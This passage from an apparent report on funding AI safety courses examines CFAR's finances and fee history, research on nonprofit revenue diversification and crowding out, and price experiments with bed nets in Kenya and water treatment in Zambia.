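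In its proposal, CFAR listed improvements it wanted to make, such as producing up-to-date financial reports and measuring whether its workshops changed people's plans. It expected to reach about 80% of these milestones on time with a grant and about 15% without one.

It also listed the work staff had to do for each participant: persuading them to attend, assessing any request for financial aid, explaining where to go, asking about food allergies, and making sure they paid the deposit and then the balance. A free course still involves some of this work, such as asking about allergies, but not collecting payment.

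Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. Most of it, $720,000, was for improving the organisation by raising salaries, hiring an executive assistant and someone to run operations, using outside accountants, and having senior staff spend less time on sales. Another $95,000 paid half the cost of an additional employee, and $120,000 funded a free European version of SPARC for about 20 students.

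The remaining $100,000 was for workshop scholarships, all in the first year. That would pay for 25 full places at $3,900 each, about as many as one workshop held. If CFAR recorded this grant money as workshop revenue, its workshops would have looked more self-sufficient than they were.

The funder cared most about the people the workshops brought into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and especially into work on AI risk. It thought CFAR had played a significant role in founding the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. It also credited a summer programme that CFAR ran for MIRI with finding researchers to work there, but it later reviewed MIRI's work and substantially lowered its estimate of those recruits' value.

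Open Philanthropy considered CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expected, and worried that the workshops might mostly attract people with no background in machine learning.

It planned to ask afterwards how impressive the scholarship recipients were, and how likely they would have been to attend without the money. The second question matters because if a recipient would have paid the fee anyway, the scholarship brings CFAR no new participant and only replaces the participant's money with the funder's.

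### Why CFAR decided to sell fewer workshops

By late 2017 CFAR had taught 275 newcomers that year, up from 167 in 2016. It told donors that if it had enough money, it would run only two of its standard paid workshops in 2018. A business with enrollment growing like this would probably have tried to sell more of them.

CFAR wanted to spend the time on what it called special programmes. These included a summer fellowship for future AI safety researchers, seven workshops for people who wanted to help with AI safety in other ways, and nine advanced workshops for former participants. Most of these programmes had needed to be free because CFAR wanted the strongest candidates, whether or not they could pay.

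CFAR estimated that a special programme did 3.3 times as much good as a standard workshop, and the last row of the table uses that weighting. CFAR expected each standard workshop to make about $30,000 in profit, so if the fundraiser failed completely, it would run about nine standard workshops and use the profits to pay for a smaller number of special programmes.

| Plan for 2018 | If donors gave enough | If the fundraiser raised nothing |
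|---|---|---|
| Standard paid workshops | 2 | 9 |
| Special programmes | 24 | About 11 |
| Profit from standard workshops | $60,000 | $270,000 |
| Estimated impact | 81 | 45 |

On these numbers the second plan would achieve about 55% as much as the first, which is also the figure CFAR gave.

The 3.3 figure is a rough estimate. CFAR rated the impact of its own former participants, and it had picked people for some of the special programmes because they already wanted to work on AI safety. Some of them would have worked on it without CFAR. On the other hand, CFAR capped the difference between its most and least influential alumni at a factor of 100, though it thought the true difference was much larger.

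The first plan's advantage doesn't depend much on that estimate, though. It has 13 more special programmes and only seven fewer standard workshops, so it comes out ahead even if a special programme is worth only slightly more than half a standard workshop. Most of the advantage comes from extra money, since the first plan would have cost $340,000 more than CFAR expected to have, while the second was meant to break even. The comparison is therefore good evidence that donations paid for a lot of extra activity at CFAR, and weaker evidence that paid workshops were a poor use of its time.

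Whether it made sense for CFAR to charge for workshops depended largely on how its fundraiser went. While CFAR was short of money, income from paid workshops kept its free programmes going. Once donations covered its costs, each paid workshop took up a week that staff could have spent on a free one, since they could run only so many events in a year.

The second plan would also have made it harder for poorer people to attend, because CFAR could only have made $30,000 from each standard workshop with what it called "sufficiently limited scholarships".

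CFAR also might not have been able to sell many more places. Earlier in 2017 it had scheduled six standard workshops in a row and filled only five. It described finding participants as "Actually Hard", and said recruiting for free programmes was significantly easier. Filling nine workshops a year looked feasible, since CFAR had run nine in 2014. But its planned payroll and office costs for 2018 were $770,000, and at $30,000 per workshop it would have needed 26 to cover them, or one every two weeks.

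### Where the money came from in 2019

CFAR's income reached about $2.2 million in 2018. Half came from one grantmaker, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave $800,000 of that for the down payment on a venue in Bodega Bay, California.

CFAR says it received about $1.5 million in 2019 up to 1 December, with 84% coming from grants and 16%, or about $240,000, from workshops. Workshop revenue had fallen by nearly half from $435,000 in 2014. Its spending rose from $840,000 in 2014 to about $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019.

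The FAQ's claim fits 2014 quite well but doesn't fit 2019. In 2014, fees paid the direct cost of the workshops and 45% of basic operating expenses, which CFAR could fairly call about half. In 2018, CFAR spent about a quarter of its $2.6 million budget, or roughly $650,000, on salaries. Even if the 2019 workshops had cost nothing to run, $240,000 would not have paid half of a salary bill that size, and CFAR had other overheads.

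The sentence is probably left over from an earlier version of the page. The FAQ also mentions "over 1000" alumni, whereas CFAR now reports total attendance of about 1,900 at its longer programmes, counting some people more than once. The prices on the page are recent, so CFAR seems to have updated them without revising the explanation below them.

Open Philanthropy had been giving CFAR about $500,000 a year since 2016, roughly twice what CFAR's workshops brought in during 2019. Open Philanthropy then decided to end its general support with a final grant of $375,000 in 2020, which would cover a little over three months of CFAR's expected spending of about $115,000 a month. To replace $500,000 a year with fees, CFAR would have had to run another 17 paid workshops a year at the profit per workshop it had expected in 2017.

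CFAR had about 12 months of funding left, including expected grants and repayments. It preferred to have 18 months, and was looking for new funders to avoid major cuts. MIRI owed it about $215,000 for AI safety programmes CFAR had run. MIRI was the closest CFAR had to a large sponsor, but it was also a charity, and its payment depended on the same kind of donors as CFAR's grants.

### Five years with few workshops

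CFAR stopped running its regular workshops in early 2020. CFAR (2025) describes what followed as "narrative bankruptcy", meaning roughly that it no longer believed its own account of its purpose. Anna Salamon, the co-founder who now leads it, says she changed her mind that year about recruiting people for MIRI and about what kinds of organisation could make things better. Open Philanthropy withdrew at about the same time, but Salamon doesn't give money as the reason for the break.

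By June 2022, CFAR had received more than $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*.

That autumn CFAR ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic. It explained that they were experimental, and that it wanted to get away from the attitude of "offering you a product" and have everyone at the workshop build something together. Three years later, CFAR said that grants had been easier to find at the time, and that running standard workshops for free would now be imprudent.

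### What donors and customers had thought they were buying

In a December 2025 appeal for CFAR, Salamon wrote that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 had come from people worried about AI risk. She said they gave because CFAR found recruits for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety groups, or because they thought it would reduce the risk in some other way.

A significant part of workshop revenue came from effective altruists who had heard that the workshops would make them better at doing good. She wrote that they objected less to the $3,900 price because they regarded it as "an EA expense". They also paid because the instructors presented themselves as having knowledge to pass on.

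This is Salamon's recollection, and she offers no survey or sales breakdown to support it. But she was in a good position to know, and the account is not flattering to CFAR. If she is right, some of the people who paid were making something close to a donation, so the fees are weaker evidence of a market for reasoning workshops than they seem. These people also belonged to the same movement as the donors, so a scandal or a change of opinion within it could have reduced fees and donations at the same time.

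The overlap makes CFAR's early sales more relevant to AI safety courses, because it means that people who cared about AI risk paid thousands of dollars for training they thought would help. But these people were already committed, unlike the newcomers whom introductory courses try to reach.

Salamon also regrets how the recruiting affected the workshops. She was constantly frightened about AI risk, and she was most interested in participants who might do good safety research, give money, or spread CFAR's ideas. She was less attentive to people with unfamiliar skills, though the staff might have learned something from them. Participants had paid to attend, but her interest in them had more to do with CFAR's mission than with what they had come for.

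Duncan Sabien, who was CFAR's curriculum director and left in 2019, put it more harshly in a comment on the CFAR relaunch announcement. He wrote that some staff had agendas, often unstated, that could come before participants' interests. He thought this caused no problem for at least 95% of participants, but he would still discourage friends and family from attending the new workshops. He declined to give details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the cases were. Two other former instructors publicly welcomed the workshops' return, and Salamon says most of the people she heard from welcomed it too.

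She believes the first new workshop avoided the problem. CFAR no longer tells people that attending, donating or working there will help with AI risk, and it no longer aims to recruit for AI safety. In doing so, it has given up the main reasons people used to have for paying it.

### The relaunch

In its 2025 announcement, CFAR set fees of $2,000 to $5,000, slightly above the scale now on its website. The fees were meant to cover the extra cost of each workshop and a small part of the cost of running the organisation, so that CFAR would roughly break even. The full price when CFAR started in 2012 was $3,900, which Salamon noted was worth about $5,500 in 2025 money, so even the new top price is lower after inflation.

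CFAR also spends much less than it used to. All its instructors and curriculum developers now work very part-time for an hourly wage, and it no longer has an office. Salamon made the change mainly because full-time work had been hard on the instructors, many of whom had worked more than 60 hours a week. She also wanted CFAR to be able to change course or close more easily, without staff losing their whole livelihood.

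The first new workshop took place on 5–9 November 2025 in California. CFAR said it "went quite well". The workshop lost about $28,400, or more than $1,100 per participant if 25 people attended, as planned.

This figure and the $30,000 profit that CFAR had expected from a workshop in 2017 probably measure different things, so the fall may be less steep than it looks. The 2017 figure left out staff time. CFAR now says that a workshop's result depends partly on how many staff it has, which suggests that the new figure includes their pay. A workshop has about a dozen staff and volunteers for 25 participants. Including instructors' salaries would have reduced the 2017 profit.

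CFAR said that a workshop with 25 people paying full price would make money, but that smaller groups and financial aid could lead to a loss. It planned four workshops for 2026 and assumed that each would do as badly as the one in November. The first would be in Austin, Texas, where having to rent a venue seems to have added $17,000 to the expected loss.

| CFAR's plans for 2026 | Expected net cost |
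|---|---|
| Four workshops | $130,600 |
| Administration | $72,000 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| Bodega Bay venue | $20,000–50,000 |
| Total | About $250,000–280,000 |

In this budget, workshops cost donors about as much as everything else combined. CFAR assured donors in 2013 that their money wasn't subsidising participants, but for 2026 it asked donors to subsidise them. The FAQ's claim is therefore less accurate now than it was in 2019.

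CFAR was willing to take the loss partly because it uses workshops to develop and test its teaching, so some of the cost is closer to research than to running a course. CFAR thinks that if its programmes are any good, participants should eventually be able to fund more of the cost. It would welcome this because it would get better feedback, though it might still make exceptions for students and others without much money.

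Renting out the Bodega Bay venue was expected to bring in about $200,000 in 2026, against costs of $285,000. CFAR's own use of the building would save it perhaps another $35,000 to $65,000. Inkhaven's residents spent a weekend there, so a little of CFAR's earned income now comes from another programme that charges participants.

When CFAR launched its appeal, it had $129,000, enough to last about four months. It hoped to raise at least $125,000 and ideally $200,000. Earlier in 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $150,000 and a private donor had given $166,000. Each gift was larger than the expected combined loss on all four workshops.

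Salamon later wrote in a comment on Manifund that CFAR had missed its fundraising goal but had kept planning workshops, and that the donations had helped to pay for them. The Austin workshop was due in January 2026, and CFAR scheduled the next for 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. The eight-month gap put CFAR well behind its plan to hold four workshops that year.

Salamon wrote in CFAR's December appeal that it did not yet have a proven plan for financial sustainability. If the new approach couldn't cover its costs, she would look for other sources of income, and if that failed, she would close CFAR rather than go back to its old way of raising money. She guessed that CFAR would survive.

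An AI safety course could still appeal to donors who want more people working on AI risk, as CFAR did until 2020, so CFAR's recent trouble raising money is weak evidence about such a course's chances of getting grants. The loss on the November workshop is more relevant, because a residential course with a similar number of staff would have similar costs. But that was only one workshop, and CFAR's first of its kind in three years.

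Even without donations, CFAR expected to keep operating for a while. As a last resort, it could sell the Bodega Bay venue, which would fund a few more years at its current size. That reserve came largely from the grant it received for the down payment in 2018.

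## Does fee income make revenue steadier?

In 2019 CFAR got 84% of its income from grants and 16% from workshops. A second source like this could make revenue steadier, because grants and fees may not fall in the same years. If a foundation cuts its support while students keep enrolling, total income falls by a smaller percentage than grant income does. The benefit depends on the size of each source, how much each varies, and how closely the two are correlated.

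### The arithmetic of two sources

Let *w* be the share of income that comes from grants, so that fees supply 1 − *w*. Let σg be the yearly swing in grants and σf the yearly swing in fees. Each swing is a standard deviation, roughly how far a typical year's percentage change lies from the average. The correlation ρ is 1 if grants and fees always rise and fall in step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Then, for total income:

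*variance = w²σg² + (1 − w)²σf² + 2w(1 − w)ρσgσf*

The swing in total income is the square root of the variance. Mixing sources helps because the shares are squared, so a source that supplies half the income adds only a quarter of its own variance to the total. If ρ is positive, the last term reduces that benefit.

Suppose grants swing by 40% a year and fees by 30%. With 84% of income from grants, the first term is 0.1129 and the second is 0.0023. If the two sources are uncorrelated, total income swings by 34%. If ρ is 0.7, the last term adds 0.0226 and the swing is 37%. The table also shows what happens if fees are less steady than grants.

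| Share of income from grants | Fees swing 30%, ρ = 0 | Fees swing 30%, ρ = 0.7 | Fees swing 60%, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 84% | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| 50% | 25% | 32% | 46% |
| None | 30% | 30% | 60% |

When fees and grants are unrelated, an even split between them is steadier than either source alone. At a correlation of 0.7, the even split swings more than fees alone, so most of the improvement over grants alone comes from assuming that fees are the steadier source. If fees swing by 60%, adding them makes income less steady. In general, a small amount of fee income steadies a grant-funded organisation only if the correlation multiplied by the swing in fees is smaller than the swing in grants (ρ × σf < σg).

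The formula describes revenue, but an organisation pays its permanent staff out of the margin on its courses. Qu (2016), in *Two Essays on Nonprofit Finance*, argues that this kind of analysis should use net returns for each source rather than changes in gross revenue. In the earlier example of a 25-place workshop, five empty places reduced fee revenue by 20% but the margin by 37%. The share of overhead that courses cover can therefore vary a lot even when fee income looks fairly steady.

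### Why fees and grants may fall together

CFAR's paying participants and its donors came largely from one community, and other AI safety courses would probably recruit from the same circles that fund them. Many potential students work in technology, and some potential donors own shares in AI companies. A collapse in the value of those companies could leave the donors with less to give and the students worried about their jobs.

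Opinions can also spread between paying students and grantmakers. The fear that newcomers will never catch up with AI systems, for example, could put off both.

Fees can depend on grants too, as does the rent that MATS pays Lighthaven. If a foundation funds one organisation's courses and also gives a second organisation the money to buy places on them, the first organisation's fees and grants both depend on that foundation's decisions.

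Other events would make fee income and grants move differently. Engineers who lose their jobs may have more time for a course, and news of a serious AI accident could bring in students before any foundation has changed its budget. So 0.7 is a guess at a bad case, and the true figure could be much lower.

Much of the research on nonprofits doesn't measure this correlation and often uses a concentration index instead, which is the sum of the squared income shares. The index is 0.73 for an 84/16 split and 0.50 for an even one, whether the two sources are unrelated or always rise and fall together.

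Qu shows how this can mislead, using six years of tax filings from 22,612 American nonprofits. Returns from fundraising moved closely with returns from savings and securities, so a charity that added investments to its donations would look better diversified on the index without being much safer. Returns from rent and special events were less correlated with returns from fundraising, though those correlations were not statistically significant.

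Qu left out programme fees, partly because a charity can't simply drop a loss-making service that is central to its mission, so the work gives no estimate of ρ for grants and course fees. Qu does relay a warning from corporate finance that many investments have tended to fall together in a crisis. If course fees behave the same way, ρ will be highest in the years when an organiser most needs a second source of income.

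### What happened at other nonprofits

The best-known evidence for mixing income sources is *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (Carroll and Stater, 2009). It studied almost 300,000 American nonprofits from 1991 to 2003 and found that revenue was less volatile at those that relied more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. However, *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, Stanford Social Innovation Review's account of the study, notes that an organisation's size mattered more than its mix of income.

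*Managing Risk and Growth of Nonprofit Revenue* (Denison, Yan and Butler, 2019) looked at each revenue source separately, using tax returns from 104,691 American nonprofits for 1998 to 2003. The average organisation's revenue growth had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, close to the 40% in the example above. Typical revenue was around $750,000 a year in 2000 dollars, so many of these charities were no bigger than a small AI safety training organisation.

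Their regression compares each source of income with government grants. All else equal, an organisation funded entirely by programme fees would have a swing 11 points lower than one funded entirely by government grants, while one funded entirely by contributions would have a swing 29 points higher. A private foundation's money most likely counts as a contribution here, so the relevant comparison for AI safety is between contributions and fees, a gap of about 40 points. Moving 16% of income from contributions to fees would then be associated with a swing about 6.5 points smaller.

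That is a worthwhile difference, and slightly larger than the formula gives for two unrelated sources. But the regression explains only about 9% of the variation in volatility between organisations, so an organiser couldn't predict one charity's volatility well from its income mix. The same 16% shift also went with revenue growth about three percentage points lower each year.

*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* (Mayer and colleagues, 2014) found that the effect of diversification depends on which source replaces which. When nonprofits diversified by replacing earned income with donations, their revenue became less volatile, but their expected revenue also fell. This seems to contradict Denison and colleagues, who associate donations with more volatility and faster growth. The two findings can be partly reconciled if the nonprofits that made this change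 had depended heavily on earned income, since they would then gain from almost any second source. The same logic would favour adding fees to a course funded almost wholly by grants.

Other studies have found benefits in concentrating income. Von Schnurbein and Fritz (2017), in *Benefits and Drivers of Nonprofit Revenue Concentration*, studied just over 200 Swiss fundraising charities and found that those with more concentrated income grew more between 2005 and 2012. This doesn't refute Carroll and Stater, because growth is different from steadiness, but it does suggest that gaining stability can mean growing less.

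*Revenue Composition and Financial Health*, which is harder to dismiss, covers 11,335 emergency health and humanitarian nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and concludes that diversification harmed their financial health. These organisations work in unusually volatile conditions, and their income has little in common with course fees. Choi, in a University of Georgia dissertation on economic crises, likewise finds that the value of diversification depends on what an organisation does, and that applying one rule to every organisation can backfire.

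A much smaller study, based on an online survey with 170 respondents, found evidence to the contrary. In *Does revenue diversification predict financial vulnerability among non-governmental organizations in sub-Saharan Africa*, Despard, Nafziger-Mayegun and colleagues (2017) report that having four or more types of revenue was associated with an 87% lower probability of financial vulnerability than having one. A course that adds participant fees to its grants would have only two types of revenue.

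Hung and Hager (2019) did a meta-analysis of many studies of revenue diversification. In *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*, published in Nonprofit Quarterly, they write that diversification sometimes helps, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes does harm. The results differ partly because the studies measured financial health in many ways, including revenue growth, assets, operating margins and survival. Hung and Hager advise managers to study their own case.

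### Why steadier charities may not owe it to fees

This evidence doesn't show that charging would make an AI safety course's income steadier. Denison and colleagues compared different organisations, not the same organisation before and after it introduced a fee. Many nonprofits that get a large share of their income from fees are colleges, clinics and similar bodies whose customers need them every year. That recurring demand makes their income steady, and a reading group on AI risk wouldn't create it by charging.

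Nonprofits also choose their sources of income partly according to who benefits from their work. Denison and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations that mostly provided private benefits relied on earned income, while those that served the wider public relied more on donations. The benefits of CFAR's workshop are more private than those of a course meant to increase the supply of safety researchers.

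Unusual gifts create another problem. A charity might earn $200,000 in fees every year and once receive a bequest of $1 million. The bequest would raise both the share of its income that comes from contributions and the volatility of its revenue. In a regression, contributions would then be associated with volatility, but the charity wouldn't have been better off refusing the money.

Financial stress can also lead nonprofits to diversify. *Funds' Diversification* (2019) describes a study of 501 New Jersey nonprofits from 2008 to 2011, in which those with more diverse revenue reported more financial stress. Diversification may have strained them, but organisations already short of money in a recession also had good reason to look for new sources.

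Denison and colleagues also dropped any organisation from their large sample that didn't have returns for all six years, which would have removed charities that closed during that time. The study therefore can't show whether fees made closure less likely, and closure is the outcome that worries an organiser most.

*Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023) offers organisers better evidence that mixing income sources can make revenue steadier. It uses data from 2008 to 2012 and a fixed-effects regression, which compares each organisation with itself over time and so removes lasting differences such as being a university. Combining sources that tend to move in opposite directions appeared to reduce both ordinary swings and extreme losses. The study does not show whether the fees and grants of an AI safety course would move in opposite directions.

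### Does charging put donors off?

Fees could also reduce donations, an effect economists call *crowding out*. Nonprofit Quarterly gives the example of a museum visitor who buys a book in the gift shop, feels he has done his part, and ignores an appeal for donations. The museum makes $15 on the book but loses a $150 gift.

Charging could plausibly reduce later donations to courses whose former participants become donors, as many of CFAR's did. If a course earns $300 per participant after direct costs, but one participant in ten who would otherwise have given $3,000 later now gives nothing, the course has gained nothing by charging.

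On average, though, the effect in other fields is tiny. Hung (2019), in *Knowledge Advancement in Nonprofit and Public Management Research*, combined 298 estimates from 25 studies of commercial income and donations. The average correlation was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.063 to −0.006), which accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in donations. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, so it doesn't support Hung's interpretation that each extra dollar earned reduces donations by three cents. Converting it into cents would require knowing how much each one varies.

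Crowding out was stronger in American studies than in others, which is bad news for American organisations like CFAR. It was weaker in studies of education charities and in those that followed organisations over several years. Hung also combined 42 studies of the link between commercial income and nonprofits' broader capacity, and found a correlation of −0.003, which was not statistically significant. However, 25 of those studies measured capacity by donations, so this is largely the same evidence.

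Commercial income can help with fundraising. A charity whose grants all come with conditions may have no money it is free to spend on finding donors, and Hung suggests that earnings can pay for this work.

Most of this research concerns donors in general, whereas AI safety training depends on a few professional grantmakers. A grantmaker is likely to read the budget before deciding, and if it sees $50,000 in expected fees, it may reduce its grant by the same amount. The course would then have the same total income and the extra work of charging fees. If the grantmaker also promises to cover any shortfall in fees, income will be very steady, but because of the promise rather than the fees. Before introducing fees, an organiser would benefit from asking grantmakers how fees would affect their grants.

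### The cost of selling

Every source of income takes staff time, and Nonprofit Quarterly warns that a new one may at first cost more than it brings in. A course that already has plenty of applicants would have to do less selling than CFAR did, but it would still have to handle payments and refunds.

If a free online course with 200 participants a year began charging $200 each, and everyone stayed and paid, it would take in $40,000. If the extra work of charging took half the time of an employee who costs $80,000 a year, it would use up all of that income. At 1,000 participants, the fees would bring in $200,000, and the same systems might handle most of the payments. Charging therefore suits large courses better than small ones, although small organisations are often the most exposed to a single funder.

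Selling costs also make the margin less steady, because the organiser has to pay the employee even in a bad year, when recruiting students probably takes more work than usual.

Managing several sources of income also adds costs. Von Schnurbein and Fritz describe a study of Austrian nonprofits in which the cost of overseeing and accounting for money rose as income became more diverse, sometimes faster than the income. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Truth or Consequences* adds that a new line of business needs new skills, systems and capital, which charities don't always foresee. Some diversity helped the organisations the article examined, but few entered three or more lines of business.

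William Foster of the consultancy Bridgespan told Stanford Social Innovation Review that 90% of the nonprofits that reach $50 million get 90% of their money from a single source. He thinks it is hard enough to find one source that suits an organisation's work. His figure covers only organisations that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others relied on one source and failed. Still, a small team that is good at winning grants could reasonably decide that another month spent on proposals would bring in more than a month spent selling course places.

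### When students stop coming

Grants often last a year or more, so an organisation that loses its main funder usually has some notice. Course fees arrive one cohort at a time, so a workshop that doesn't fill causes a shortfall within weeks, unless the organiser has already sold places on the next one.

The extreme case was the pandemic in 2020, when distancing rules stopped in-person courses and fundraising dinners at the same time, so charities that relied on both lost two sources of income. Courses that could move online had a better chance of keeping their fees, but a residential workshop couldn't move online without losing much of what people were paying for.

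Demand can also fall without anything closing. A coding bootcamp sells a route into a programming job. If employers stop hiring beginners, or AI tools take over beginners' work, the bootcamp loses its main selling point however well it teaches. An AI safety course that sold engineering skills to career changers would face the same risk. Algoverse's sales could also fall if universities or employers stopped giving weight to papers written by students.

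Evidence from ordinary recessions is more reassuring. Denison and colleagues found almost the same link between fees and steadier revenue in the years before 2001 and in the downturn that followed. But they also cite Hodge and Piccolo (2005), who found privately funded agencies less vulnerable to economic shocks than those funded commercially or by government. Both results are weak evidence about optional courses, which people can postpone more easily than medical treatment or a degree.

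How much a collapse in demand hurts depends on how far the organisation has come to rely on it. Take an organisation with an income of $1 million a year:

| What goes wrong | Loss if fees supply 16% | Loss if fees supply 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fee income falls by 80% | $128,000 | $400,000 |
| The funder behind half of its grants leaves | $420,000 | $250,000 |

With fees at 16%, losing the funder is by far the greater danger. At 50%, that danger is smaller, but the organisation could lose almost as much from a bad year for enrolment. The net loss from low enrolment would be a little smaller than the lost fees, because some direct costs would fall too.

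### Getting from one grant to the next

Supporters of charging can accept all this and still want a modest fee, because the fee only has to keep the organisation alive while it looks for another grant, not replace grants. Foster makes a related point, reading Carroll and Stater's study as showing that the first 5% or 10% of diversification matters most.

The formula supports him only weakly. Raising fee income from zero to 10% of revenue reduces the swing from 40% to 36% if fees and grants are unrelated, and to 38% if their correlation (ρ) is 0.7. Raising it further to 20% reduces the swing by nearly as much. If a small fee income is especially valuable, the reason must lie outside the formula.

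The most likely reason is that a charity can spend its surplus from fees on anything within its purposes, whereas a foundation may restrict a grant to a particular project. A charity with plenty of money in the bank may therefore still be unable to pay its office manager. Qu cites a survey of faith-based nonprofits that relied on donations, in which more than half had temporarily used restricted money to cover a shortage of unrestricted funds. A few thousand dollars a month of unrestricted income could keep an organiser from having to do the same.

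Suppose a training organisation needs $25,000 a month to keep its three most important employees. Its main grant ends in June and the next funder will decide in October, so it needs $100,000 for the four months. If courses bring in a surplus of $4,000 a month, they cover only $16,000 of this. But if the organisation has saved that surplus for the previous two years, it has another $96,000, which is enough to cover the rest.

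Savings provide most of the protection in this example, and they needn't come from fees. Denison and colleagues note that nonprofits can soften the effects of volatile revenue with savings and short-term loans, provided their income grows enough to pay for them. An unrestricted gift of $100,000 would protect the same organisation just as well, without requiring it to sell anything. But many small charities can't find a donor to give that much, and for them two years of modest surpluses may be a more realistic way to build a reserve.

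Organisers also have less freedom to spend fees before a course has run. An organiser who sells places in June for a September course owes those participants the course or a refund, so spending their fees on salaries before then would amount to borrowing from them.

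## How does a price change who applies and who finishes?

A free course that introduces a fee will lose some applicants, and both its income and its usefulness depend on which ones. A fee deters people who can't afford it and people who could pay but don't care enough about the course. It may also make those who have paid try harder, because they don't want to waste the money. Economists call this a *sunk-cost effect*, since the money is gone whether or not the person turns up.

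A high completion rate is a weak argument for charging, because a fee can raise the rate by changing who starts, even if fewer people finish. Suppose 100 people start a free course and 50 finish. A $100 fee puts off 35 people who would have dropped out and 15 who would have finished. That leaves 50 people who start and 35 who finish, so the completion rate rises from 50% to 70% while the number of graduates falls by 30%.

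The best experiments on prices come from other fields, mainly cheap health products in Africa and university tuition in Michigan. Their results apply only partly to AI safety courses.

### Bed nets in Kenya

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested the claim that charging for a product stops it from going to people who won't use it. They randomly assigned the price that 16 Kenyan prenatal clinics charged pregnant women for insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria. Some clinics gave the nets away, and others charged 10, 20 or 40 shillings. The highest price, 40 shillings ($0.60), was a tenth of the full price. Four more clinics served as a control group.

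When the nets were free, 99% of the women took one. Uptake was only 7 percentage points lower at a price of 10 shillings and 17 points lower at 20, but it was 58 points lower at 40.

When researchers visited some of the women at home a few months later, those who had paid were no more likely to be using their nets than those who had received them free. This comparison is imprecise because few women had bought a net at 40 shillings. The fall in overall use is clearer. At the clinics that gave nets away, 70% of the women surveyed had a net and were using it, and the share was about 54 percentage points lower at 40 shillings.

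Charging for nets didn't direct them to the women who needed them most, either. Cohen and Dupas tested for anaemia, a common symptom of malaria in pregnancy, and found that women who paid were no sicker than the clinics' other patients. The researchers suspect that many women had no spare cash, since most people in the area already knew about the nets and the benefits were large.

They also give a formula for the right subsidy when some people take a product without using it. Applied to a course, it becomes:

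*best subsidy per place = k × (extra finishers ÷ extra participants)*

If each finisher brings other people a benefit of *k*, the subsidy should equal *k* times the share who would finish among the extra participants a slightly larger subsidy would attract. If half of them would finish, the subsidy should be half of *k*. In Kenya, charging 40 shillings for a net instead of giving it away reduced use almost as much as it reduced uptake, with a ratio of 0.95. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.31, so the true ratio could be much lower.

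J-PAL, a research network on poverty, reports in its summary *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* that this study and others like it helped persuade policymakers to reduce fees for important preventive health products.

Cohen and Dupas say that their results for bed nets in Kenya don't apply to products the public hasn't heard of, because people may take a low price for such a product as a sign of poor quality. An AI safety course is such a product, and some of the people BlueDot surveyed said that a very cheap course would make them doubt it. Charging a price could therefore attract a few applicants who would have ignored a free course.

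### Water treatment in Zambia

Charging could still make sense if it mostly deterred people who would have wasted their places. This is hard to test, because screening out such people and the sunk-cost effect would both lead to higher use among those who pay more. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2007), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, found a way to separate the two effects.

In 2006, a sales team went door to door in Lusaka, offering about 1,000 households a bottle of Clorin, a bleach that makes drinking water safe. Each household was offered a random price between 300 and 800 kwacha. The top price, about $0.25, was what shops charged. Households that agreed to buy then opened a sealed envelope containing an unexpected discount, which made the bottle free for 40% of them. About two weeks later, surveyors returned to ask about Clorin and test the household's water for chlorine.

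If two households agreed to different prices but then paid the same amount, any difference in how they used the bottle should come from screening. If they agreed to the same price but received different discounts, any difference should come from what they paid.

The evidence for screening was strong. Nearly 80% of households bought at 300 kwacha and about half at 800. For each additional 100 kwacha that buyers had agreed to pay, the share using Clorin in their drinking water was 3 to 4 percentage points higher. Buyers at the higher prices were no richer or better educated than the rest, and willingness to pay predicted use much better than education or wealth did.

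The amount households actually paid made no detectable difference to use. The data rule out an increase of more than 3.6 percentage points in reported use for each additional 100 kwacha, or 1.9 points in the chlorine test. Paying something rather than nothing may have increased use slightly, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell. Cohen and Dupas also found no sunk-cost effect when they gave surprise discounts to some of their Kenyan buyers.

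The surveyors in Zambia also asked people whether they would finish a bottle of juice they disliked. More than 20% said they would if it had been expensive but not if it had been cheap. Yet these people didn't use Clorin more when they had paid more for it. So if course participants said in a survey that a fee would keep them motivated, that would be weak evidence that it would.

Ashraf and colleagues knew of only one earlier field experiment on sunk costs, a small study of theatre season tickets by Arkes and Blumer (1985). People who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than people who received a surprise discount, but the difference disappeared in the second half. Theatre tickets are more like a course than bleach is, because both require people to keep turning up. If a course fee worked the same way, it might improve attendance for the first few weeks and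 then stop helping.

The Zambian study is better evidence about screening at very low prices than at higher ones. At 800 kwacha, a bottle cost about 0.1% of an average urban household's monthly income. CFAR's lowest fee, $1,900, is about 30% of a month's income for someone earning $75,000 a year. At prices like that, whether someone refuses depends much more on how much money they have.

### Screening out people who aren't interested yet

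Screening people by price suits water treatment because a household that doesn't care about clean water today probably won't use the treatment next week. It suits an introductory course less well, because the course is supposed to change what people care about.

The organisers of BlueDot's 2022 alignment course later traced its 342 participants. They estimated that 18 were working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 were about two years later. Of the additional 105, 85 had already wanted to work in the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest when they applied, and the organisers thought most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

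The numbers are rough because the organisers were judging their own work, partly from survey answers. Still, the applicants least likely to pay appear to have been among those whose careers the course changed most. For the 85 who were already interested, the main benefit was reaching a useful job sooner.

Similarly, about half of the participants who answered AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 survey said they would not have engaged with AI safety without its discussion groups for newcomers, and about a quarter said so in summer 2024. Only 18 people answered the first survey and eight the second, so these figures are very uncertain.

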